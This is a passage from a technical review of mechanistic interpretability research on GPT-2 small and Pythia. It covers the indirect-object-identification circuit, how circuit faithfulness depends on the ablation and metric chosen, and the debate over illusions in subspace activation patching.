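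They found these heads by working backwards from the output with a new method, path patching. Ordinary activation patching of a head also changes every later head that depends on it. Path patching isolates the head's direct influence on one chosen receiver, which can be the final logits or the query, key or value of a later head.

1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on a prompt from the same template with three unrelated names. Save the output of every head.
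2. Run the IOI prompt again, taking one head's output from the three-name prompt and holding all other heads at their original outputs. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run the IOI prompt once more, changing only that input, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

Wang and colleagues called the three heads with the largest positive direct effect on the logits "name movers". As a check, they calculated what each one would output if it attended only to a given name. Over 95% of the time, that name was among the five tokens whose logits the output increased most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

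"Interpretability in the Wild" also reports four S-inhibition heads that influence the name movers' queries. These heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Reversing the position signal took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Reversing the name signal only lowered it to 1.77.

The evidence is thinner for the early part of the circuit. Wang and colleagues said they had not had time to fully check the duplicate-token and induction heads. They also left the MLP layers intact in all their experiments and did not study them, although the model cannot do the task if all MLP layers after the first are ablated.

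### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang et al. replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over prompts that use the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar of the sentence. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference of the circuit $C$ under this mean ablation, and $F(M)$ is that of the full model $M$.

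**Faithfulness** asks whether $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's 3.56.

**Completeness** asks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same damage to both. For any set of heads $K$ in the circuit, the following score should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

The score is large if the model has a second mechanism that the circuit leaves out, because removing the first one then ruins the circuit but not the model. The score was small when $K$ was a random set of heads or a whole class of heads. But when a search added heads to $K$ one by one to maximize the score, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of the sets found this way mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

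**Minimality** is the criterion that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, *Interpretability in the Wild* identifies a set of other heads such that, once that set is removed, also removing the head changes the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This is a weak requirement, and the paper acknowledges that some heads contribute little.

A comparison with a simpler circuit shows that faithfulness alone is weak evidence for a circuit. This "naive" circuit had 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers, yet its gap from the full model was only 0.1, smaller than the 26-head circuit's. The naive circuit did worse on completeness when $K$ was a random set or a class, but the search found similarly large failures in both circuits. By the paper's own account, the 26 heads were not a complete explanation.

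### Scrubbing the circuit

One co-author later applied causal scrubbing, which tests the claimed connections as well as the heads. Everything outside the circuit received its input from a prompt with the same template but different random names. MLP layers could still pass on any information, because the paper made no claims about them.

The scrubbed model's average logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the original, compared with 87% in the faithfulness test. A stricter version, which also limited the paths through the MLP layers, kept 22%. In the first version, the standard deviation across prompts was 57 percentage points, but with 100 prompts the standard error of the average is only about 6 points, too small to explain the fall from 87%.

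The co-author suggested that the score was lower because resampling activations does more damage here than averaging them, and because the faithfulness test allowed connections that the circuit does not include. For example, name movers could read the induction heads' output directly from the second "John", although in the circuit this information passes through the S-inhibition heads. The co-author concluded that the explanation was worse than the 87% had suggested, but not bad enough to call the paper's claims strongly into question, and guessed that many other paths matter but cannot be described briefly.

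The 50% figure is fairer than the 22% figure, which also penalizes the circuit for paths the paper never claimed to explain. The 50% does not mean half the explanation is wrong, because the swaps can cause spoofing here too.

### Heads that make up for missing ones

Ablating all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, although path patching had identified them as the main source of the answer. Other heads compensated, and Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest of these backup name movers. Later researchers call this compensation self-repair.

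Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it does not depend too much on any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without any form of dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may still contribute in GPT-2.

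The negative name movers account for part of it. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), they lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have already favoured. Without the name movers' signal, they attend about equally to both names and no longer suppress "Mary" in particular. Ablating the name movers therefore removes their boost to the "Mary" logit but also weakens the negative name movers' suppression of it.

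Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect on ordinary text in GPT-2, Pythia (a family of open models of different sizes) and Llama-7B. They compared the change in the right token's logit after ablating a head with the change in the head's own direct contribution to that logit (DE):

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

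Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is the difference, 0.3, and an ablation score understates the head's direct contribution by that amount.

Some self-repair doesn't involve any other head or neuron. Before the model computes its logits, a normalization step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If the scale goes from $S$ to $S'$, the logit changes by

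$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

For example, if a logit were 15 and the ratio $S/S'$ were 1.02, the first term would be +0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit would fall by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of self-repair.

They also found that self-repair is imperfect and noisy. For the same head, it can be nearly absent on one token and exceed the lost contribution on another, so researchers cannot correct ablation scores by a fixed factor. Because of self-repair, the importance of a head in the IOI circuit depends on which other heads the experimenter has already ablated, and some heads in the circuit, such as the backup name movers, may do little in the intact model.

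### Prompts that the algorithm should fail

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a weakness in the model. If GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they repeated the indirect object by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model ranked the subject above the indirect object in 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

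This is good evidence that the model uses repetition, although Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found such prompts without knowing about the circuit. It also raises a problem for the three-step algorithm, which should discard both names and leave no answer, whereas the model was still right about three-quarters of the time.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the circuit itself on similar prompts in which the indirect object appeared two or three times. The table gives average logit differences.

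| Mentions of the indirect object | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

With three mentions of "Mary", the original circuit's score was 2.6 times the model's, even though the algorithm it supposedly carries out should fail. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers evaluate circuits. The original circuit keeps the output of the duplicate-token heads only at the second "John", and mean ablation removes their output at the second "Mary". The circuit therefore gets no signal that "Mary" is also repeated, and it always suppresses "John", which is always the wrong answer in these prompts. In the full model nothing is ablated, and some heads attend about equally to both repeated names.

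The ordinary prompts could not have revealed this because they repeat only one name. The finding also means that the circuit's score depends partly on the researchers marking the repeated subject's position in advance.

Nainani and colleagues used path patching to find circuits for the new prompts. Both circuits reused all 26 heads and every original connection, and added only 10 connections for each additional mention of the indirect object. They kept about 77% of the model's logit difference. The heads therefore perform similar functions on a wider range of prompts than the original paper tested, which Nainani and colleagues count as strong generalization. It is still unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. One previous-token head mostly attends to whichever name came first, and both the model and the new circuit do better when that name is the indirect object. Nainani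 and colleagues left a fuller explanation to future work.

### Differences that averages hide

Even on ordinary prompts, the average logit difference can hide differences in mechanism. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. For each head, they looked for the small parts of earlier components' outputs whose removal would stop the head attending where it did. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on which name came first.

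One of the name movers received very different signals in the two groups. When the indirect object came second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item of a pair. When the indirect object came first, the name mover relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive but not conclusive. Wang and colleagues had used both name orders but averaged over them, so their single diagram could not show the difference.

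Wang and colleagues expected the position signal that the S-inhibition heads pass on to encode mainly the distance between the two mentions of the subject. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead proposes that the signal depends only on the name's relative position in the sentence. The test replaced the output of the two attention layers containing the induction heads, at the second "John", with output from almost entirely different prompts. This preserved 93% of the logit difference that zeroing the output would have removed. The section on subspace patching discusses this signal further.

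*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the published circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that GPT-2 small got wrong by ranking the subject above the indirect object. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.3% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 14.2% of its errors. On the other errors, the circuit gave the right name, so it did not explain the model's behavior. Adding 63 heads at specific positions raised agreement on errors to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of similar structure raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3%.

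Some of these errors depended on which object was being given, although the object has no role in the three-step algorithm. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads took from the object's position with what they would have taken from the word "snack". This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

Wang and colleagues did not require the circuit to reproduce the model's errors, which affect fewer than 1% of prompts. Reproducing them matters more if someone wants to use a circuit to diagnose why a model fails. The results also depend on the ablation method. The same circuit kept 96% of the model's logit difference under mean ablation and 64% under resample ablation, on a scale that subtracts the score of an empty circuit.

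### Other models and longer training

The best evidence for the circuit comes from models that Wang and colleagues did not study. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the same steps in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during 300 billion tokens of training. At each point they ablated the heads responsible for one step and compared the damage with the damage from ablating everything that could affect the next step.

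The heads responsible for each step generally accounted for more than half of this damage, and the share was more than 70% for name movers and similar output heads. These shares stayed stable through training even though individual heads changed roles. In the smallest of these models, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, while the model's performance held steady. So a list of particular heads can go out of date while the general mechanism remains.

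The Pythia circuits also differed from the one in GPT-2 small. The Pythia heads that resemble negative name movers help with the task, because they lower the logit of the wrong name. The smallest model used no duplicate-token heads. Franco and colleagues found that that model's circuits vary mainly with the wording of the prompt, whereas those of GPT-2 small vary with the order of the names. Tigges and colleagues used only 70 IOI prompts and one family of models, and they caution that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

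The published list of heads is still a standard reference. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates six automatic circuit-finding methods partly by how well their top-scoring heads match the list. A match shows that a method recovers the heads Wang and colleagues found, but a method could score lower for including other heads that also affect the model's answers.

The evidence now supports the claim that, on prompts of this form, GPT-2 small detects the repeated name and directs name-copying heads away from it, and that several Pythia models do something similar. It does not support the claims that the 26 heads are a complete account or that the model uses the three-step algorithm when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues varied the wording across 15 templates, but only one name repeated in each, and they scored the circuit only by mean ablation within each template. The outcome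 is *narrowed*.

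## Circuit scores that depend on how they are measured

The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. A score like this establishes that a circuit is *the* circuit for a task only if the score depends mainly on the circuit and little on the test, and if no other circuit would score as well. The same conditions apply to automated circuit discovery, where a program searches a model for a small set of components and connections that scores well. Since 2024 several groups have checked both conditions.

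### The choices behind a score

The usual faithfulness score compares the circuit's logit difference, with everything outside it ablated, to the full model's:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{LD_{\text{circuit}}}{LD_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

A score above 100% means that the circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the model does, and a negative score means that it prefers the wrong one. Before calculating it, a researcher has to decide several things:

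- whether to replace the ablated activations with zeros, an average, or values from another prompt
- whether to ablate nodes (components such as heads) or edges (the connections between them), since a test that keeps whole nodes also keeps connections between them that the circuit may not include
- whether a component stays intact at every token position or only where the researchers say it acts
- how to average over prompts.

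In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices in measuring circuit faithfulness.

Even the last choice can change the result. Suppose a circuit gives these logit differences on two prompts (the numbers are invented).

| | Full model | Circuit | Share kept |
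|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 140% |

Dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's gives 3/3, or 100%. Averaging the shares for the two prompts instead gives 140%. Both calculations are defensible, because the first gives more weight to prompts on which the model is confident and the second weights all prompts equally. The circuit matches the model on neither prompt, even though the first calculation gives 100%.

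### Retests of published circuits

Wang and colleagues had scored the IOI circuit by dividing its average result by the full model's average. When Miller and colleagues instead calculated the circuit's share of the full model's result on each prompt and averaged those shares, the same circuit scored substantially higher. It also scored higher when they ablated edges instead of nodes. This is surprising because ablating edges leaves fewer connections intact. The additional connections that node ablation keeps must, on balance, have worked against the right answer. With edge ablation at the specified token positions, the median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues found this concerning because that test best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues had described it.

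Ablating at every token position lowered the score, which also depended on the order of the names and the number of prompts used to compute the average activations. The middle half of the scores for individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero.

Another tested circuit recalls which sport an athlete plays, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Ablating the whole model with average values left about 33% accuracy, the rate for guessing among three sports. Under resample ablation, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, because the replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The result doesn't refute the original work, which was meant to find where the model recalls the fact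 and did not claim a full circuit.

The most useful test used a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its workings are known. At each position, the model outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so by that measure the edge belongs in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with identical information, so the edge can be left out.

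An earlier evaluation scored three automated discovery methods on this model against the circuit that zero ablation requires, although the methods used resample ablation or approximated it. None fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues compared edge-based versions of the methods with the circuit that resample ablation requires, all three recovered it perfectly. They concluded that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the researcher has chosen an ablation method and a metric.

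### Statistical tests of six circuits

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) therefore turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests.

1. Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
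2. Independence: when the circuit is ablated, the performance of what remains should bear no relation to the full model's performance.
3. Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

The tests covered two circuits in compiled models and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and the docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in the description of a Python function.

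| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These tests are strict, but a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests whenever the data show no clear violation, so a pass could reflect too little data. The failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues removed about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

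The discovered circuits were still far better than chance. Those for IOI and greater-than were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Such random circuits are easier to beat than they sound, because they often lack an edge that the behaviour needs. In tests of necessity, ablating the IOI or greater-than circuit surprisingly did more damage than ablating the entire model when the replacement activations came from altered prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

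### Several perfect circuits in one network

A better test would not help if several circuits passed it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Their measure of a circuit $S$ was the share of inputs on which it disagreed with the full network $g$:

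$$\text{circuit error} = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[S(x) = g(x)]$$

Many different circuits had zero error. There were also several consistent ways to interpret a single circuit's neurons as logic gates.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate values. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these two algorithms have different intermediate values. A match counted as perfect if changing those neurons always altered the output as the algorithm predicted. Each of the two XOR algorithms they tried had perfect matches in more than one place in the network.

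XOR has only four possible inputs, so many circuits can reproduce it. A language model's circuit has to work on far more prompts, which rules out more candidates, but the model also has far more components to combine. The IOI work suggests that language models can also have several circuits that fit, since a "naive" circuit with half as many heads as the published one came closer to the full model's logit difference.

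Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Any circuit that lets someone predict or control a model may be enough for those purposes, but not for claiming to have found *the* mechanism.

### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores rank circuits correctly, even if they cannot single out one circuit. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, measuring faithfulness by how close each circuit's output probabilities were to the model's under resample ablation. On separate prompts, they measured behaviour by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, including when the model was wrong. For greater-than, they instead counted how often the circuit chose a later year. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness did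 worse on behaviour.

They ran four automated methods on the IOI, greater-than, docstring and acronym-prediction tasks. ACDC goes through a model's edges and removes those with little effect on the output. EAP estimates each edge's effect from gradients, EAP-IG refines that estimate, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep.

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in behaviour when misranked (percentage points) |
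|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 |

The score is useful, since choosing at random would misrank up to half of the pairs, and its mistakes here were mostly small. Other ablations gave worse rankings. When the researchers scored altered versions of the published greater-than circuit with zero ablation, the score misranked 53.4% of pairs, and in those pairs the circuit with the better score did 25.5 points worse on average.

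Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacement activations, which give the circuit inputs it would not normally receive. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the full model's activations on some of the edges that each circuit leaves out. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 of those, restoring a nominal 5% of the excluded inputs was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, which made a success easier to find, but each successful restoration also had to work on new prompts.

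The behaviour measure is a weak reference point because it also relies on resample ablation. It compares only answers, so a circuit could score well while using a different mechanism from the model's. Not all the published circuits scored well on this measure. The IOI circuit gave the model's answer on 99% of prompts, but the docstring circuit did so on only 34%. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that the docstring circuit scores much worse under resample than under mean ablation when the test ablates edges.

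### Different analysts, different circuits

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how often two careful researchers studying the same behaviour, who could make different choices at every step, would report different things. This would matter if companies filed such analyses as the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. He used GPT-2 small and the IOI task, and varied the discovery method, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt wording and random seed, taking every option from published code. One discovery option crashed, which left 15,840 combinations, and only 7,561 of them produced a circuit.

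A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, and how large it was. If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations lead to statement $c$, the chance that two combinations lead to different statements is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

This flip rate was 73.2%, and using the same metric throughout lowered it only to 59.4%. The most common statement (41.1%) described a large circuit mainly in early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) described a small one mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined edges.

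Much of the disagreement was about size, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, against 38.2% for random circuits. The discovery methods therefore disagree less often than chance, but more than a quarter of these pairs still differ on which layers matter most. The 73.2% figure also includes disagreements between ablation methods, although the compiled model shows that different circuits can be correct under different ablations. The study covers one model and one task.

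The way researchers compare circuits can also create apparent agreement. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, some with ordinary weights and some with 75% of their weights fixed at zero. They compared the ten most-used attention heads in the circuits from each kind of model and found an overlap of 0.666, measured as shared heads divided by all heads in either set. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, which tended to favour the same positions in both models. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

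Some of their conclusions were more robust. They compared three versions of the model that had started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints. The versions ranked the same by circuit size when they repeated the extraction or represented the attention heads differently. This supports a claim about relative size but doesn't show that the extractions found the same components. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they break ties and how much overlap random selection would give.

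### The reply that many circuits share one mechanism

Circuits can differ even when the underlying mechanism is the same. A model may have several routes for the same signal, and a discovery program that removes edges one by one has to keep one and drop the others. Small differences in the data could then determine which edges remain.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues offer the best evidence for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Their task was to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training text, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

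The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but these differences do not show that the models copy rare and common tokens in different ways. Edges found for only one band also helped on the others, and edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal activations between bands gave no sign of different computations. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits.

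To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests correctly found different circuits with different functions. In the main experiment, the tests could have missed accuracy differences smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, and they did not cover individual token positions or features inside a component.

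In the same work, keeping every outgoing edge of each component that sends a signal in the circuit, rather than only the edges ACDC selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. But for the IOI circuit, the stricter edge test had raised the score, so there is no simple way to convert scores from one kind of test to the other.

Mahale argues that the reply fails for his circuits. Interchangeable circuits should get the same prompts right and wrong. His agreed on 60% of prompts, almost exactly the rate their accuracy would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

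This is weaker evidence against a shared mechanism than it appears. A third of his circuits had only 10 edges, and accuracy was about 51% at the least accurate sizes. Many of the circuits may therefore contain too little of any mechanism to agree. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy reached 95%, but those circuits made few errors, and incomplete versions of one mechanism could fail on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied simple copying and ran a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, so their result may not carry over to a task like IOI, whose published circuit has more steps.

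A fairer test would start with circuits that all reproduce the model well under the same ablation, including on prompts the model gets wrong. It would then check whether each circuit works on the inputs that produced the others, and whether swapping the circuits' internal activations leaves the answers unchanged. If both hold, the circuits are probably partial descriptions of one mechanism, and the edges they share are the best guide to it. If the circuits fail on each other's inputs or respond differently to the swaps, they describe different computations. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160m, but it repeats his original design, so it would not settle this question.

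The claim that a high faithfulness score identifies the only circuit for a behaviour has been contradicted. Different circuits can score equally well, even perfectly, and each circuit's score depends on how it is tested. A high score is still evidence that a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour under the ablation used. It is still unsettled whether the many circuits in a large model usually share one mechanism.

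## Subspace patching and the dispute over illusions

The circuits in the last three sections consist of whole heads and layers, but one head or layer can carry several pieces of information at once. To find where GPT-2 small keeps one of them, such as which of two names came first, researchers have to look for a direction or subspace inside a component. Since 2023 they have disagreed about what to conclude when patching such a subspace changes the model's answer.

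### Patching one direction

Take a component whose activations on prompts A and B are $a_A$ and $a_B$, and a direction $v$ of length 1. The projection $p = v \cdot a$ measures how far an activation extends along $v$. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

The activation now has A's value along $v$ and keeps B's values in every direction at right angles to it.

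The hard part is choosing $v$. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds it by training.

1. Write the hypothesis as a small program with named variables. For the name task, the program checks whether the subject's name came first and then outputs the other name.
2. Choose a place in the model, and define the subspace as the first few coordinates of a rotated version of its activations.
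3. Run pairs of prompts, patch the subspace from one prompt into the other, and compare the model's answer with the program's answer after the same change to its variable.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the program's answer becomes as likely as possible, then test the result on new pairs.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the patched model gives the program's answer. Geiger and colleagues used DAS on a small network trained on an equality task and found that the network carried out an intuitive step-by-step computation exactly. Patching individual neurons had missed this because each variable was spread over many neurons.

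People usually read a high score as a sign that the model stores the variable in that subspace, and a larger change in the output as stronger evidence.

### How an unused direction can change the answer

Makelov and colleagues showed how this reading can fail. If a model really stores a variable along $v$, the activation along $v$ should differ between the two prompts, and changing it should affect the output. But $v$ can also have both properties because it combines two unrelated directions. The activation along one, called the disconnected direction, differs between the prompts, but no later part of the model uses it. The other, called the dormant direction, would affect the output if the activation along it changed, but that activation is nearly the same on both prompts. Patching either direction alone therefore has essentially no effect on the output.

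Now patch along an equal mix of the two, $v = (v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}})/\sqrt{2}$, in the neurons of an MLP layer. The dormant part is the same on both prompts, so $p_A - p_B$ depends only on the disconnected part. The patch adds this difference along the whole of $v$, including the dormant part. The down-projection $W$ then cancels the disconnected part, and the layer's output is

$$W a_B^{\text{patched}} = W a_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v_{\text{disc}} \cdot (a_A - a_B)\big]\, W v_{\text{dorm}}$$

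The last term never arises in a normal run. It shifts the activation along a direction that the model does not normally use, by an amount that depends on a difference that has no effect on the model's output. The shift is proportional to $\cos\alpha \sin\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between $v$ and the disconnected direction, so it is largest when $v$ mixes the two directions equally.

Makelov and colleagues illustrated this with a network of three hidden units and no nonlinearity. The input weights are (1, 0, 1), so an input $x$ produces the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is $2 \times 0 + x = x$, and the network copies its input. Unit 1 is disconnected from the output, unit 2 is dormant and unit 3 carries the signal. The table shows the effect of patching activations from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1.

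| Direction patched | Hidden activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the projections are $5/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$. Adding their difference times $v$ raises each of the first two units by 2, so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Judged only by the output, the mix is as good a place to find the input as unit 3.

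### The MLP layer that does not matter

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name-prediction task. The layer 8 MLP sits between the S-inhibition heads, which send the position signal, and the name movers, which read it. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little.

They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch would make the model give the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, the higher logit. They trained DAS on two sentence templates and tested it on another with new names, objects and places. The main score is the share of the logit difference that the patch removes. At 100% the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name's average logit is higher.

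| What they patched at the last token | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

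The down-projection of MLP 8 turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions are disconnected from the layer's output. Patching the whole layer slightly helped the model, while patching one learned direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of this reduction vanished without the disconnected part of the direction. The disconnected and connected parts had similar lengths (about 0.65 and 0.75, in no specified order), close to the equal mix that the derivation predicts.

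A further experiment makes it hard to argue that MLP 8 encodes the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues drew random weights for the layer, trained a direction in the neurons of this random MLP, and added the resulting change in its output to the real layer's output. This direction reduced the logit difference even more than the one in the trained layer. The layer's position between the two groups of heads was therefore enough to produce the effect, regardless of what the layer had learned.

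Makelov and colleagues present the direction in the residual stream as a success. Every direction there can affect at least one later component, so they counted a direction as connected if the three name movers could read it when computing their queries. The learned direction kept nearly all of its effect under this test. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Among all heads and MLP layers, only the S-inhibition heads wrote to it differently for the two name orders. This is good evidence that the model passes on the position signal along roughly one direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers compute at a token passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch.

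### Why fact edits work in so many layers

Makelov and colleagues expect this effect to be common. Suppose that two components communicate along a direction in the residual stream, and an MLP layer between them plays no role in that communication. The layer still reads the stream, so its neuron activations vary with the signal, and much of that variation falls in the disconnected dimensions. The layer can also write to the stream in any direction, including the one the two components use. Nearly every such layer therefore meets both conditions for the effect. They support this argument with measurements, but demonstrated the effect itself in only two settings.

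The other setting was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For pairs of facts such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, DAS found directions in the MLP neurons that switched the answer from one city to the other. Patching the whole MLP layer had almost no effect, and neither did patching only the connected part of each direction.

This matters for ROME, the fact-editing method that Hase and colleagues found to work even in layers where causal tracing did not locate the fact. ROME adds a matrix $ab^T$ to the down-projection, which changes the layer's output on an activation $x$ by

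$$(b \cdot x)\,a$$

Patching along $v$ from another activation $x'$ changes it by

$$(v \cdot x' - v \cdot x)\,Wv$$

Makelov and colleagues proved that every patch along one direction has a matching rank-one edit with the same effect at the patched token. In both the patch and the edit, the projection of $x$ on one vector determines how much of another, fixed vector the layer adds to its output. The edit is permanent and also affects other tokens, but they found negligible differences in the model's predictions.

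Converting edits to patches is less exact, because a unit-length direction cannot always produce as large a change as ROME. A looser operation, $x - (v \cdot x)v$, avoids this limit by letting $v$ have any length. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, it closely approximated ROME's edits. Without the disconnected part of $v$, it had almost no effect, with every rewrite score below 0.001.

An edit can therefore create a new path to the desired answer through an MLP layer, whether or not the layer stored the old answer. Makelov and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in ROME as an editing method, since an edit is meant to change the model. They checked only the rewrite score and the overall disturbance to the layer's output, so their explanation does not cover every way edits generalize.

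### The reply

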